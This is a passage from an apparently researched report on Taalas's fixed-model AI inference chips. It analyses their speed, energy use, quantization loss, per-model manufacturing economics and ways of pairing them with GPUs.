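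They have not built the chips. They wrote the main circuits in a hardware description language, produced a 5-nanometre layout that passed the usual manufacturing checks, and estimated the power from it. They estimated the speed with a simulator of the chip and a model of the connections between chips. HC1 is stronger evidence that a hardwired language model works at all, because Taalas has put it online for people to use.

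The simulated system produces 249,960 tokens per second. It can process 216 conversations at once, because each of the 36 layers has six stages and every stage can work on a different conversation. With 216 conversations running, each user gets about 1,160 tokens per second.

Liu and colleagues put this at 5,555 times the throughput of an Nvidia H100, but that ratio is a poor guide to the design's practical gain. It implies that their H100 produced only 45 tokens per second. The four active experts in all 36 layers have about 3.6 billion weights, and at 4 bits each, an H100 could read them from memory in roughly half a millisecond. Even with the attention weights included, the limit for an H100 serving one user should be many times higher than 45 tokens per second, and batching would raise its throughput further. The comparison is also between 16 large chips and one GPU.

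The memory may be the most useful part of the design for AMD's plan. Each chip has 320 MB of SRAM for the KV cache, or about 5 GB across the system. That holds only a few hundred tokens of context for each of 216 users, while the tests used 2,000. Liu and colleagues therefore attach HBM to every chip and move the cache there when the SRAM is full. The connection to the HBM takes 6% of each chip's area and 20% of its power.

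## How fast, efficient and accurate the first Taalas chip is

HC1 generates text for one user about 70 times as fast as an Nvidia H200 GPU, and people outside Taalas have seen roughly that speed in the company's public chatbot. Its energy advantage is less clear, because a GPU serving hundreds of users at once may use about as little energy per token. Little is known about how much quality is lost to reach HC1's speed.

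### Speed for one user

Taalas ran its own speed test, with about 1,000 tokens in the prompt and 1,000 in the answer. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives the exact result as 16,960 tokens per second, which Taalas rounds to 17,000. That is 59 microseconds per token, or less than 2 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers.

Two technology news sites tried the chatbot and got slightly lower speeds than Taalas did. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 tokens per second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 for ordinary questions, such as why the sky is blue. When the reviewer asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot produced an outline in 0.064 seconds, at 15,651 tokens per second. The outline must have been about 1,000 tokens long, close to the answer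 length in Taalas's test, and the speed was 8% lower than in that test.

The chip answered "what is 2+2?" at nearly 20,000 tokens per second. A short conversation should be faster because attention has fewer stored keys to compare, but an answer of a few tokens is hard to time accurately.

CNX Software took its numbers from the chatbot's own display, and heise online probably did too, so neither test was fully independent. In August 2026, Futurum still described the speed and power figures as company-supplied and awaiting validation. But the speed would be hard to exaggerate by much, because an H200 would need more than four seconds to write the same outline, and a user would notice the difference.

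The table compares HC1 with other hardware running Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is calculated from the speeds and leaves out the time needed to process the prompt.

| System | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it | Time to write 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas | 0.06 s |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis | 0.5 s |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis | 1.1 s |
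| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis | 1.6 s |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 | Taalas | 2.8 s |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Nvidia, according to heise online | 4.3 s |

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has no stake in these chips. Taalas describes its chip as "nearly 10X faster than the current state of the art", and the chip's speed is 8.8 times the Cerebras figure. The Cerebras figure is for a commercial service that may have been handling other customers at the same time, while Taalas could use the whole chip for its test.

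Technology sites disagree about the B200 figure. Notebookcheck gives 353 tokens per second, and ITdaily gives 594. The lower number is more likely to be right, because with 16-bit weights, a B200's memory bandwidth of about 8 TB/s allows at most 500 tokens per second. ITdaily may have read the wrong bar of Taalas's chart, since 594 is close to Groq's result. Taalas doesn't seem to have understated the B200's speed, since Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured 3.85 milliseconds per token on the newer B300, or about 260 tokens per second.

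For someone reading a chatbot's answer, half a second and 0.06 seconds are both short waits. The difference matters more when software calls the model many times in a row. Fifty successive answers of 1,000 tokens would take 3 seconds on HC1, 26 seconds on Cerebras and over three and a half minutes on H200. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a contractor for Taalas, suggests using the speed to improve quality, for example by generating several answers and keeping the best, though this only helps if there is a reliable way to identify the best answer.

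#### Where the factor of 73 comes from

Taalas said in February 2026 that HC1 was 73 times as fast as an H200 at one-tenth the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*. The speeds in the table give about the same ratio, since 16,960 divided by 230 is about 74. With the speeds outsiders saw in the chatbot, the ratio would be closer to 70.

But the two chips probably used weights of different sizes. The H200's 230 tokens per second is about three quarters of its memory's limit with 16-bit weights, which is plausible for well-tuned software at that precision. HC1's weights have 3 or 6 bits. If an H200 used weights that small, its memory would allow between 800 and 1,600 tokens per second, and HC1 would be 11 to 21 times as fast as that limit.

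A real H200 would not reach the limit, partly because GPUs have no native 3-bit arithmetic and must unpack the weights first, so the fair ratio is somewhere between those numbers and 73. HC1 would still be far ahead, but some of its published lead comes from compression, which GPU operators can use too.

Nobody has published HC1's speed for conversations of several thousand tokens. HC1 should slow down as conversations get longer, because attention requires more computation as the KV cache grows.

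### Energy per token

Bajić told The Next Platform that an HC1 card uses about 200 watts. At 17,000 tokens per second, that is 12 millijoules per token. A server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts, so the whole server uses 15 millijoules per token. The Kaitchup reports about 250 watts per card, probably because it counts each card's share of the server. All of these power figures come from Taalas.

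The claim of one-tenth of the power doesn't fit these figures well. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so an HC1 card draws a little under a third as much. If the claim is about energy per token for a single user, it greatly understates HC1's advantage, because an H200 at full power and 230 tokens per second would use about 3 joules per token, roughly 260 times as much as HC1. A factor of ten would be right for an H200 that produces about 6,000 tokens per second across all its users. Taalas may have meant a comparison like that, but Bajić doesn't explain the number in his announcement.

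The H200's energy per token falls so steeply with more users because batching spreads the energy used to read the weights across them. HC1 doesn't use this energy, so its advantage is largest with one user and shrinks as more users are added.

How far it catches up depends on how long the conversations are. In *99.5k tps on a B200*, a developer reports 99,500 tokens per second in total from one B200 running Llama 3.1 8B. The developer didn't measure power, but at the B200's rated 1,000 watts, the chip would use 10 millijoules per token, slightly less than HC1 needs.

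That result probably doesn't apply to the conversations in Taalas's test. At 99,500 tokens per second, a B200 can read only about 80 MB of memory per token, enough for the 16-bit KV cache of about 600 tokens of context. The conversations must have been short, unless the developer compressed the cache or counted prompt tokens, which take much less time to process.

In Taalas's test, the conversation grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens while the model writes the answer. The average cache is 197 MB, and reading it limits a B200 to about 41,000 tokens per second, however many users it serves. At 1,000 watts, that is 25 millijoules per token. Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve this to 12 millijoules. Both figures are best cases for the GPU, so HC1 should be at least as efficient as a B200 with a very large batch on conversations of this length, and perhaps twice as efficient or better.

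However, users would notice a big difference in speed. If 800 people share 41,000 tokens per second, each gets about 51, while the one user of an HC1 gets 17,000. HC1 can therefore give one person an almost immediate answer with the energy a GPU needs for the same answer when hundreds of users share it and wait longer. An operator who already fills large batches, and whose users don't mind the wait, would save much less energy by switching than the single-user comparison suggests.

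#### Total throughput with many users

Taalas publishes HC1's speed per user but not its total speed across several users. The Next Platform notes that HC1 doesn't need batching to be fast, but that doesn't show whether a second user could use the idle layers without slowing the first or would halve the first user's speed.

If all 32 layers could work on different users' tokens at once without slowing down, the chip would produce about 540,000 tokens per second. The practical maximum is certainly lower, because the SRAM would leave each user very little context and the chip would draw more power with more of its circuits busy. Even so, a second user at full speed would nearly halve the energy per token if the power hardly rose. Total throughput is therefore the most useful number Taalas hasn't released. Without it, it's unclear whether the figure of 12 millijoules per token is close to the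 best HC1 can do or several times too high.

Cost comparisons have the same problem. The Kaitchup puts Llama 3.1 8B on HC1 at about $0.0075 per million tokens, and calls this 13 times cheaper than the $0.10 that Cerebras charges. But the first number looks like an estimate of Taalas's costs, while the second is a retail price, which also has to cover idle hours and profit.

A card serving one user around the clock would generate about 540 billion tokens a year. To achieve a cost of $0.0075 per million tokens, it would have to cost no more than $4,000 a year to own and run. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would be only about a twentieth of that. The cost per token on HC1 therefore depends mainly on the card's price and how many hours a day it is in use. Taalas had not announced a price when heise online wrote about the launch.

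### What 3-bit weights do to the answers

Bajić writes that HC1's mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights "introduces some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks". He says Taalas used a custom 3-bit format because low-precision formats had no common standard when the company began the design.

A 3-bit weight can take only 8 values, compared with 64 for a 6-bit weight and more than 65,000 for a 16-bit weight. If a group of weights lies between −1 and 1 and the allowed values are evenly spaced, 3-bit values are 0.29 apart, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.14. With 6 bits, the largest change is 0.016. A single rounding error hardly matters, but each output of a layer is the sum of thousands of products, and the errors pass through 32 layers.

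Designers usually mix precisions to put the extra bits where rounding does the most damage. Taalas hasn't said which weights get 6 bits. Storing more weights at 6 bits would improve the answers, but the chip has little room left.

The Kaitchup's author, who worked for Taalas on evaluation and quantization, writes that the compression is very aggressive for Llama 3.1 and "clearly impacts model quality". This criticism carries some weight because the author has a reason to praise the chip. The author also expects better quantization to be the easy part of improving it. Neither the newsletter nor Bajić gives a test score, so it is unclear from them whether HC1 gets 2% or 20% fewer answers right than the original model.

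The chatbot trials don't help much in judging the chip's accuracy. CNX Software warns that the answers aren't always correct, but attributes this to the model having only 8 billion weights. A GPU running the original model would also make mistakes. heise online considers the effect on tasks harder than simple chat an open question.

Any loss of accuracy would be fairly easy to measure, since Taalas opened its service to developers. A tester could put the same few thousand questions to HC1 and to Llama 3.1 8B on a GPU with 16-bit weights. Adding a GPU version with 4-bit weights would show how much of the loss is specific to Taalas's format. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the speeds in the table are for models that share a name but may differ noticeably in ability.

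LoRA adapters could correct some of the rounding errors, but they would use SRAM that the KV cache also needs. HC2's standard 4-bit format should also help. Many model developers already prepare 4-bit versions of their models, so Taalas might be able to use a version whose quality others have tested.

### The DeepSeek R1 figure is a simulation

Taalas's figure of 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek R1 did not come from working chips. The Kaitchup labels it a simulation of a multi-chip system. *Toronto's Taalas Breaks Cover With a Hardwired AI Chip*, an AIBars article, says it was demonstrated on 30 HC1 chips, but those chips could not hold the model.

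The simulated cost is 7.6 cents per million tokens, about 10 times the cost of running Llama on a single HC1. But thirty chips generating 12,000 tokens per second for one user would spend about 42 times as much chip time on each token as that HC1. Taalas must have assumed that several users share the chips, perhaps four or more, or that each HC2 chip will be much cheaper to run than an HC1. The first assumption seems more likely, since a pipeline of 30 chips has plenty of idle circuits to share.

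Measured speeds for large models are much lower than the speed Taalas simulated. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports more than 700 tokens per second for a single user of DeepSeek R1 on OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, and Taalas's simulation is about 17 times as fast. GPUs are also improving quickly. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported in November that one session on an Nvidia GB300 rack reached 848 tokens per second, up from 596 about a month earlier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a different model from R1, so this result is weak evidence of how a GB300 would compare with Taalas's system. But a 42% gain in a month on the same rack means any lead Taalas calculated in February is out of date.

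### Progress against the 2026 schedule

Taalas expected its second model, the mid-sized reasoning model, to reach its labs in spring 2026 and its online service shortly afterwards. There is no sign that it came out. In August, Kwon described the products for larger models as still in preparation. Futurum's analysis from the same month discusses only the Llama chip, and Park's article on the completed purchase in November doesn't mention a second model.

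It is odd that nobody mentioned a working reasoning model, since one would have been a strong selling point for a company that AMD was about to buy. News coverage of the acquisition could easily have missed it, or Taalas may have had the chip working in its labs without releasing it.

It is also unclear what the second model was going to be. The Next Platform expected a 20-billion-weight Llama 3.1 by summer, but no such model exists, since Meta released Llama 3.1 only with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. SiliconANGLE gives 20 billion as the target for HC2, so The Next Platform may have mixed up two projects. With HC1 technology, a model of that size would need three chips. It would have been the first public test of whether Taalas can link chips without losing much speed, which the DeepSeek R1 simulation depends on.

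Taalas planned to deploy a frontier model on HC2 in winter, which could mean as late as March 2027, so the chip isn't late yet. But the purchase may have changed the plan, and Futurum wrote in August that it would not assume the HC1 line continues in its current form.

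## What it takes to make a chip for each new model

An operator can load a new model onto a GPU in minutes. A fixed-model chip needs new wiring for every model, which Taalas says it can deliver in two months because only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers differ between models. The wait matters little if the model stays in use for a year or two. But if a better model replaces it after six months, the cards may well lose money because they can't run anything else.

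### From finished weights to a working card

Taalas hasn't published its procedure in detail, but a chip of this kind has to go through roughly these steps:

1. **Quantization.** Engineers round the weights to the values the chip can store and test the rounded model. The tests need to be thorough, because the rounding becomes permanent.
2. **Wiring pattern.** Software translates each weight into a connection at a particular spot on the chip. It then checks the result against the model and against the factory's design rules.
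3. **Masks.** The factory makes a mask for each of the two custom layers. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, which the factory prints onto a silicon wafer with light.
4. **Finishing the wafers.** The factory takes part-finished wafers out of storage, adds the two custom layers and then adds any layers that belong above them.
5. **Packaging and testing.** Workers cut the wafer into chips, package them and mount them on cards. They can test a card by comparing its answers with those of the same quantized model on a GPU.

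A chip's wiring sits in a stack of layers above its transistors, and the connections to individual ROM transistors are usually low in that stack. If Taalas's custom layers are also low, the factory still has to add much of the wiring after them, and the chip Taalas starts from is less finished than the "nearly complete chip" that Reuters reporter Max Cherney describes.

Packaging should be fairly simple, since HC1 has no HBM to attach. Defects could be a bigger problem. GPU makers can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip, because the cores are interchangeable. On HC1 every region holds different weights, so no region can replace a broken one unless the designers added spares. One wrong weight among 8 billion would hardly matter, but a fault in a circuit that every token passes through would ruin the chip. Taalas hasn't said what share of its chips work.

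### An older method with the same idea

In the early 2000s, several companies sold structured ASICs. An ASIC is a chip made for one application, and a structured ASIC started from a wafer with ready-made blocks of logic and memory. The customer changed only the wiring between them. This cost less than designing a whole chip, and the chip was faster than an FPGA, which its owner can reconfigure after manufacture. But customers paid for blocks their designs didn't use.

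Language models suit this approach better than most circuits, because their layers repeat the same structure with different weights. Taalas's two masks can also change the path data takes through the chip, so one stock of wafers could serve models of somewhat different shapes. But the two masks can't add SRAM or a new kind of attention circuit, so a model that needs either one requires a new base chip, with a full set of masks.

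Designing a new base chip takes much longer than two months. For its inference chip Jalapeño, OpenAI reports nine months from design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. The two-month cycle therefore works only if new models resemble those the base chip was designed for.

### What happens in the two months

Published accounts disagree about where Taalas's two months begin and end:

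| Source | What takes about two months |
|---|---|
| Bajić's announcement | Everything from receiving an unfamiliar model to having it in hardware |
| The Next Platform | Everything from the weights to cards that run the model |
| Cherney | TSMC's work to complete the customized chip |
| SiliconANGLE | Tape-out, using Taalas's own tools |

Cherney's account is the most specific and comes from an interview with Bajić. If TSMC alone needs two months, three months in total seems more realistic, because quantization, packaging and testing also take time. SiliconANGLE may be using "tape-out" loosely. If the term is literal, the design work takes two months before TSMC starts, and the total is at least four months. Even that would be quick, since Cherney puts fabrication alone at roughly six months for a processor such as Nvidia's Blackwell.

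All of these versions assume a stock of part-finished wafers. Someone has to pay for the wafers before knowing which models they will hold, and they lose their value if the next generation of the chip arrives before they are used. The factory also needs free capacity at the right moment. In a forum discussion, one participant strongly doubted that Taalas could get advanced chips made on a two-month schedule whenever it wanted. Another, who had worked on chip design in the early 2010s, wrote that getting a manufacturing slot at TSMC was a large part of the difficulty. AMD can probably help with this, because it buys far more from TSMC than a start-up with 25 employees could.

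A chip for a second model would be the best test of Taalas's two-month claim, but the company doesn't appear to have released one. Nine months passed between HC1's launch and the completion of AMD's purchase, enough for four two-month cycles. Nobody outside Taalas has yet seen it produce a chip in the planned two months.

HC1's timeline doesn't establish how long it takes to make a chip for a new model. The chip appeared 19 months after Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, but Taalas was also designing the base chip during that time. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, suspects a long lead time because the switch to 4-bit weights has to wait for the next generation. However, the number format is probably part of the base chip, so the wait is better evidence about the lead time for new generations than for new models.

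### What a new model costs

Taalas spent $30 million developing its first product, which heise online considers very little for a chip of this type. The money covered salaries, the design and the first full set of masks, so a second model on the same base should cost much less.

TSMC doesn't publish its mask or wafer prices, but the $30 million puts a rough upper limit on the cost of masks. If HC1 needed about 100 masks, they cost at most $300,000 each on average. Two average masks would then cost at most $600,000, although the custom ones may cost more than average.

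For 6-nanometre wafers, dust42 gives a "back of napkin" estimate of $0.20 per square millimetre. A standard 300 mm wafer would cost about $14,000 and fit about 63 chips the size of HC1. If there were one defect per 10 square centimetres, a fairly ordinary rate, about 44% of the chips would have no defects, and each good chip would cost about $500 before packaging.

Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customized chip "in reasonable volumes". By that ratio, chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million. The ratio can't hold for every model, because 1% of a $5 million training cost is $50,000, which wouldn't pay for the masks. The Next Platform also suggests that customers might order a few hundred thousand to a few million chips. At $500 each, even 200,000 chips would cost $100 million.

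Changing only two layers saves the most for models that fit on one chip. For a larger model, each chip in the pipeline holds different weights and needs its own two masks. A model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips of the size Taalas plans for HC2, and therefore 100 custom masks, about as many as a complete new chip needs. At $300,000 each, the masks would cost $30 million, which is 1% of the training cost only if training cost $3 billion.

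### How long a chip takes to pay for itself

An operator that already has GPUs can calculate how long a model must stay in service before a fixed-model chip pays off:

days to break even = fixed cost per model ÷ (saving per token × tokens served per day)

The cards belong in the fixed cost, because they are useless for any other model. GPUs don't, since they can go on to run the next one. The example below is for Llama 3.1 8B on HC1 and assumes the following:

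- **One-time cost:** $2 million per model, of which $0.6 million is for masks and the rest for engineering, testing and trial wafers.
- **Cards:** $2,000 each, or four times the estimate for the bare chip.
- **Output:** 17,000 tokens per second when a card is busy, or 1.47 billion tokens a day at full use.
- **Running cost:** 0.1 cents per million tokens. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour is about 0.04 cents of this.
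- **GPU cost:** 2 cents per million tokens, which AI Central's *Hardwired* gives for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on comparable open models.

The GPU figure is plausible for this model. At $3 an hour, a B200 producing 41,000 tokens per second, the limit calculated earlier for conversations like those in Taalas's test, also costs 2 cents per million tokens. The saving is therefore 1.9 cents per million tokens.

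With 1,000 cards, the fixed cost is $4 million. If the cards are busy half the time, they generate 734 billion tokens and save about $14,000 a day, so the savings cover the fixed cost after roughly 290 days. The table gives the break-even time in days for other cases.

| Number of cards | Busy all day | Busy half the time | Busy a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 790 | 1,580 | 3,150 |
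| 1,000 | 140 | 290 | 570 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 160 | 320 |

The one-time cost is too large to recover in a reasonable time with 100 cards, but it hardly matters with 10,000, where the break-even time depends mainly on the price of the cards. At $4,000 per card, 10,000 cards that are busy half the time would take about 300 days to break even instead of 160.

The cards are so fast that they are hard to keep busy. If each person's requests use 20,000 tokens a day, keeping 1,000 cards at half use would take about 37 million people, all willing to use the same small model. The result would improve if the chip could serve several users at once without slowing down, but only for an operator with enough additional requests to fill it.

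How long a model stays in use also has a large effect. If the operator with 1,000 half-busy cards replaces the model after six months, it has recovered about $2.5 million of its $4 million. If it keeps the model for two years, it ends up about $6 million ahead. These figures assume that GPUs don't get cheaper, but so far they have done so quickly. If the GPU cost were 1 cent per million tokens from the start, breaking even would take about 600 days.

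Bajić is more optimistic, saying the economics work if customers keep a model for about three months or more, according to TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. In the table, the economics work that quickly only with 10,000 cards that are busy all day.

But a customer who needs very fast answers would compare HC1 with another fast service, not with a GPU that hundreds of users share. Groq charges 6 cents per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, according to AI Central. Against that price, the 1,000 half-busy cards break even in about 90 days, so three months is reasonable for customers who would otherwise pay for a fast service. The comparison somewhat favors HC1, because Groq's price includes a profit and the cost of idle hours.

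### How long models stay in service

The obvious objection is that developers release new models too quickly. The Chinese company Tencent released Hy4 Preview on 29 August 2026, after releasing its predecessor, Hy3, in July (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Hy4 Preview*). Anyone who had started making chips for Hy3 on the day of its release would still have been waiting for them when Hy4 Preview came out. The new model is also much larger, with 770 billion weights instead of 295 billion, so at 20 billion weights per chip it would need 39 chips instead of 15.

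Companies can keep using an old model after a new one is released. AI Central argues that they often keep a model for months or years once they have built software around it and checked its answers. ITdaily sees little reason to change the model in a workflow that already does its job. Keeping an old model makes most sense for narrow tasks such as sorting messages or extracting names from documents, where a model can be good enough that a better one adds little. Users of a coding assistant, however, notice improvements and may leave for a competitor with a newer model.

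Llama 3.1 8B has itself stayed on the market for a long time. The Kaitchup notes that Cerebras still sold access to it in February 2026, 19 months after its release. In the interview, Bajić said that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022, still had significant commercial use. He has an interest in saying so, and TBPN Digest gives no numbers. A model can also stay on sale long after most of its users have left, which would leave the cards idle.

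Bajić also points to the complaints when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, less than two years after its release. The complaints show that some people become attached to a model. The developer of a closed model decides how long customers can keep it, but a company that owns cards with an open model can use them for as long as the hardware works.

The calculation above depends on how long the model stays attractive after the cards arrive. If a model is attractive for a year and the cards take three months to arrive, they have nine months to earn back their cost. Testing the model on GPUs first would shorten that period but make an expensive mistake less likely. AMD might have customers run such a test on Instinct GPUs before they move the model to Taalas chips, according to *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji that cites unnamed sources. AMD hasn't confirmed this.

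### What an operator can still correct

Suppose a company finds after delivery that its model gives bad advice in some situations. On a GPU, it could load a corrected set of weights. With a fixed-model chip, it has three ways to change the behaviour without replacing the cards:

- **Change the prompt.** The operator can put instructions or current information in front of each request. This is quick, but the text uses context, and HC1 has room for a few thousand tokens at most.
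- **Add a LoRA adapter.** This can adjust the model's style, its refusals or its skill at a narrow task. The Kaitchup sees "endless possibilities" here, which seems too hopeful given how little SRAM HC1 can spare.
- **Filter the requests and answers.** A separate program or model can block harmful content, and the operator can update it at any time. It can't make a wrong answer right, but it can reject the answer and ask for another.

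A filter would also need to be fast. HC1 writes 1,000 tokens in 0.06 seconds, so a half-second filter on a GPU would remove most of the speed advantage the customer paid for.

These methods can fix many small faults, but none of them can give the model a new vocabulary, more layers or the general ability of a larger model. The worst case is a serious flaw that an operator discovers soon after delivery and can't correct from outside. In the example with 1,000 cards, the operator would lose nearly all of the $4 million, while an operator with GPUs would lose some working time.

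### Why open weights are easier to use

Taalas needs a model's complete weights before it can make the chip. Bajić writes that the company chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because the model was small and openly available, which minimized logistical effort. Anyone can download open weights and start work, subject to the licence.

A laboratory that keeps its weights secret would have to trust the chip maker and the factory with them, because the wiring pattern contains the whole model. The finished chips would also be a risk, because engineers have read the contents of old mask ROMs under a microscope. Doing this with billions of tiny connections would be far harder, but a leading model might be valuable enough for someone to try. An operator can't erase a fixed-model chip before selling it, as it can a GPU's memory, so a cautious laboratory would probably keep the cards in its own data centres and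 destroy them after use.

Closed laboratories have a timing advantage. They know when they will release a model and could send the final weights to the factory a few months earlier, so that the cards are ready on release day. A chip maker that relies on open models usually gets the weights at the same time as everyone else.

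## How fixed-model chips and GPUs could share the work

AMD has not published how it will divide work between Taalas chips and Instinct GPUs in the systems it plans to build. Researchers and other chip companies have described several ways to split inference between different processors, and four of them could suit a fixed-model chip. These four differ mainly in how often the two chips have to communicate, from once per request to more than a hundred times per token.

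| Arrangement | Fixed-model chip | GPU | What crosses the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Answers some requests | Answers the rest | Text, once per request |
| Prefill–decode split | Writes the answer | Processes the prompt | The KV cache, once per request |
| Speculative decoding | Drafts tokens | Checks the drafts | A few token numbers, once per draft |
| Attention–feed-forward disaggregation (AFD) | Runs the feed-forward layers | Runs attention | A vector, twice per layer for every token |

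### Routing whole requests

Routing is the simplest arrangement. Software reads each request and sends simple or urgent ones to a fixed-model chip running a small model, and the rest to GPUs running a larger one. Whichever hardware receives the request generates the whole answer, so the network carries only text, about 4 KB for 1,000 tokens.

Users of the fixed model get their answers almost at once, and the GPUs have less work. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite an estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three open-source agent programs make to large models. The GPUs' work could fall by a smaller share, because easy calls often have short answers. If half of all requests go to the fixed model and need 200 tokens each, while the other half need 2,000 each, the GPUs still generate 91% of the tokens.

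Some requests look easy but turn out to be hard, and the fixed model answers them quickly but poorly. To catch these, an operator could have the fixed model try every request first and send the ones it fails to the GPUs. On HC1, a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens adds only 0.06 seconds. If the large model on the GPUs writes 100 tokens per second and the fixed model's answer is good enough half the time, the average wait for a 1,000-token answer falls from 10 seconds to about 5.

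The difficulty is knowing which answers are good enough. Some are easy to check, for example by running tests on code. Manohararajah and Thangarasa describe a similar scheme that Google DeepMind has for spotting misuse of its Gemini models. A very cheap classifier passes about 8% of the traffic to a larger model, and together they do better than the larger model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. There is no similarly simple way to judge whether an essay or legal advice is right.

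Routing also depends on how capable the fixed model is. To estimate this for HC1, Manohararajah and Thangarasa had Taalas's public service continue the openings of various documents. They then compared its choice of tokens with those of the original Llama 3.1 8B and of 35 quantized versions whose quality they had already measured. They estimate that HC1 needs 14.6% more bits than the original (error range 12.5% to 16.9%) to encode the same text, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts it. That would put HC1's 8-billion-weight model at about the level of a good model with 1.7 billion weights. The method is indirect, and their company competes with Taalas. An operator should probably route to HC1 only what it would trust to a very small model.

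The same service holds at most 6,144 tokens of context, so the router would have to send any longer request to the GPUs, even an easy one.

A fixed-model chip could also run a guard model that screens requests and answers for a larger model. Anthropic's first classifiers for screening its Claude models added 23.7% to the cost of inference. Anthropic estimates that the next generation adds only about 1%, so a special chip would save little. A guard also needs new weights when people find ways around it, but a fixed-model chip can only be updated with an adapter.

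### Prefill on GPUs, decode on the fixed-model chip

Running prefill and decode on separate chips is standard industry practice, according to *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026). One reason is that a long prompt can delay other users' answers when both phases share a GPU, and another is that each phase can run on hardware that suits it (*Callo*, 2026). In a system with Taalas chips, the GPU would process the prompt and copy the finished KV cache into the fixed-model chip's SRAM. The fixed-model chip would then generate the answer without using the GPU again.

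Both chips must run the same model, because one model can't use the keys and values that another computes. They should also use the same rounded weights, because a GPU running the original 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B would produce slightly different keys and values from those HC1 would compute.

The cache for a 1,000-token prompt is 131 MB at 16 bits per value. A network connection of 400 gigabits per second takes 2.6 milliseconds to transfer it, and HC1 could generate about 45 tokens in that time. The delay is minor for a 1,000-token answer, which takes HC1 59 milliseconds.

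The cache must also fit in the SRAM, with room for the answer. At 16 bits per value, the 6,144 tokens that Taalas's service can hold would take 805 MB. That is so close to the upper bound for all the SRAM on HC1 that the chip probably stores the cache in fewer bits per value. The GPU would then have to convert its cache to the same format.

HC1 probably wouldn't gain anything from having a GPU process the prompt. Prompt tokens can follow one another through the chip's 32 layers, so in the best case HC1 could process a 1,000-token prompt in about 2 milliseconds. An H200 would need at least 16 milliseconds for the arithmetic alone, plus the time to transfer the results to HC1. Taalas hasn't published a prefill speed for HC1, and the real speed may be much lower than this best case. But unless it is several times lower, sending the prompt through a GPU would make the user wait longer for the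 first token.

The GPU would be more useful as a reserve. If a conversation became too long for the Taalas chip's SRAM, a GPU running the same model could finish the answer more slowly. The operator could then offer long contexts without refusing requests, and short conversations would stay fast.

Some newer models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, ease the memory problem by storing keys and values in compressed form. Hadidi puts the cache of such a model at about 35 KB per token at 8 bits, compared with 131 KB for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits. A context of 131,072 tokens would need 4.6 GB. If each HC2 chip has no more than the 0.69 GB of SRAM estimated earlier, the 34 chips needed for a model of DeepSeek R1's size could together hold at most five conversations of that length. A GPU with 432 GB of HBM has room for far more.

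Hadidi also shows that prefill, which this arrangement leaves on the GPUs, used between 38% and 85% of the power in simulated systems with new prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Even a decode chip that used no energy could save only the remaining 15% to 62%.

### Drafting on the fixed model, checking on the GPU

In speculative decoding, the large model keeps the small model's draft up to the first token it rejects, then adds one token of its own. The draft therefore affects how fast the answer arrives, but the large model still determines its content. This makes drafting a suitable job for a heavily quantized chip, whose errors slow the answer but are removed before it reaches the user.

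Both chips receive the prompt, and each keeps its own KV cache. In each round of drafting, the fixed-model chip sends a handful of token IDs, and the GPU returns how many it accepted and the token it added, an exchange of tens of bytes. Some versions exchange more data, such as *DuoDecoding* (2025), which runs the small model on a CPU and the large one on a GPU and also passes the probabilities of possible tokens between them.

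#### The speed-up formula

*H-Spec* (2026) gives the average time per token as the time to draft and check, divided by the number of tokens this yields. Let *a* be the probability that the large model accepts a drafted token, *k* the number of tokens in each draft, and *c* the time to draft one token as a fraction of the time the large model takes for one pass.

The large model always contributes one token. The first drafted token survives with probability *a*, the next only if both are right, with probability *a*², and so on. The expected yield is 1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ, which equals (1 − *a*^(k+1)) / (1 − *a*). The round takes *k* drafting steps and one pass of the large model, or *kc* + 1 in units of that pass. So:

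speed-up = (1 − *a*^(k+1)) / ((1 − *a*)(*kc* + 1))

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, each round yields 3.69 tokens. If drafting a token takes a tenth as long as a large-model pass (*c* = 0.1), the round takes as long as 1.5 passes and the speed-up is about 2.5. With *c* = 0.01, it takes as long as 1.05 passes and the speed-up is about 3.5.

The table shows other cases with five drafted tokens. The *c* = 0.67 column comes from measurements that Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite. A draft model with only half a billion weights took 7.6 milliseconds to generate six tokens on an Nvidia B300, while a full pass of gpt-oss-120b took 1.9 milliseconds on another Nvidia system.

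| Acceptance rate | c = 0.67, small model on a GPU | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.31 | 1.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.46 | 3.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 3.12 | 4.46 |

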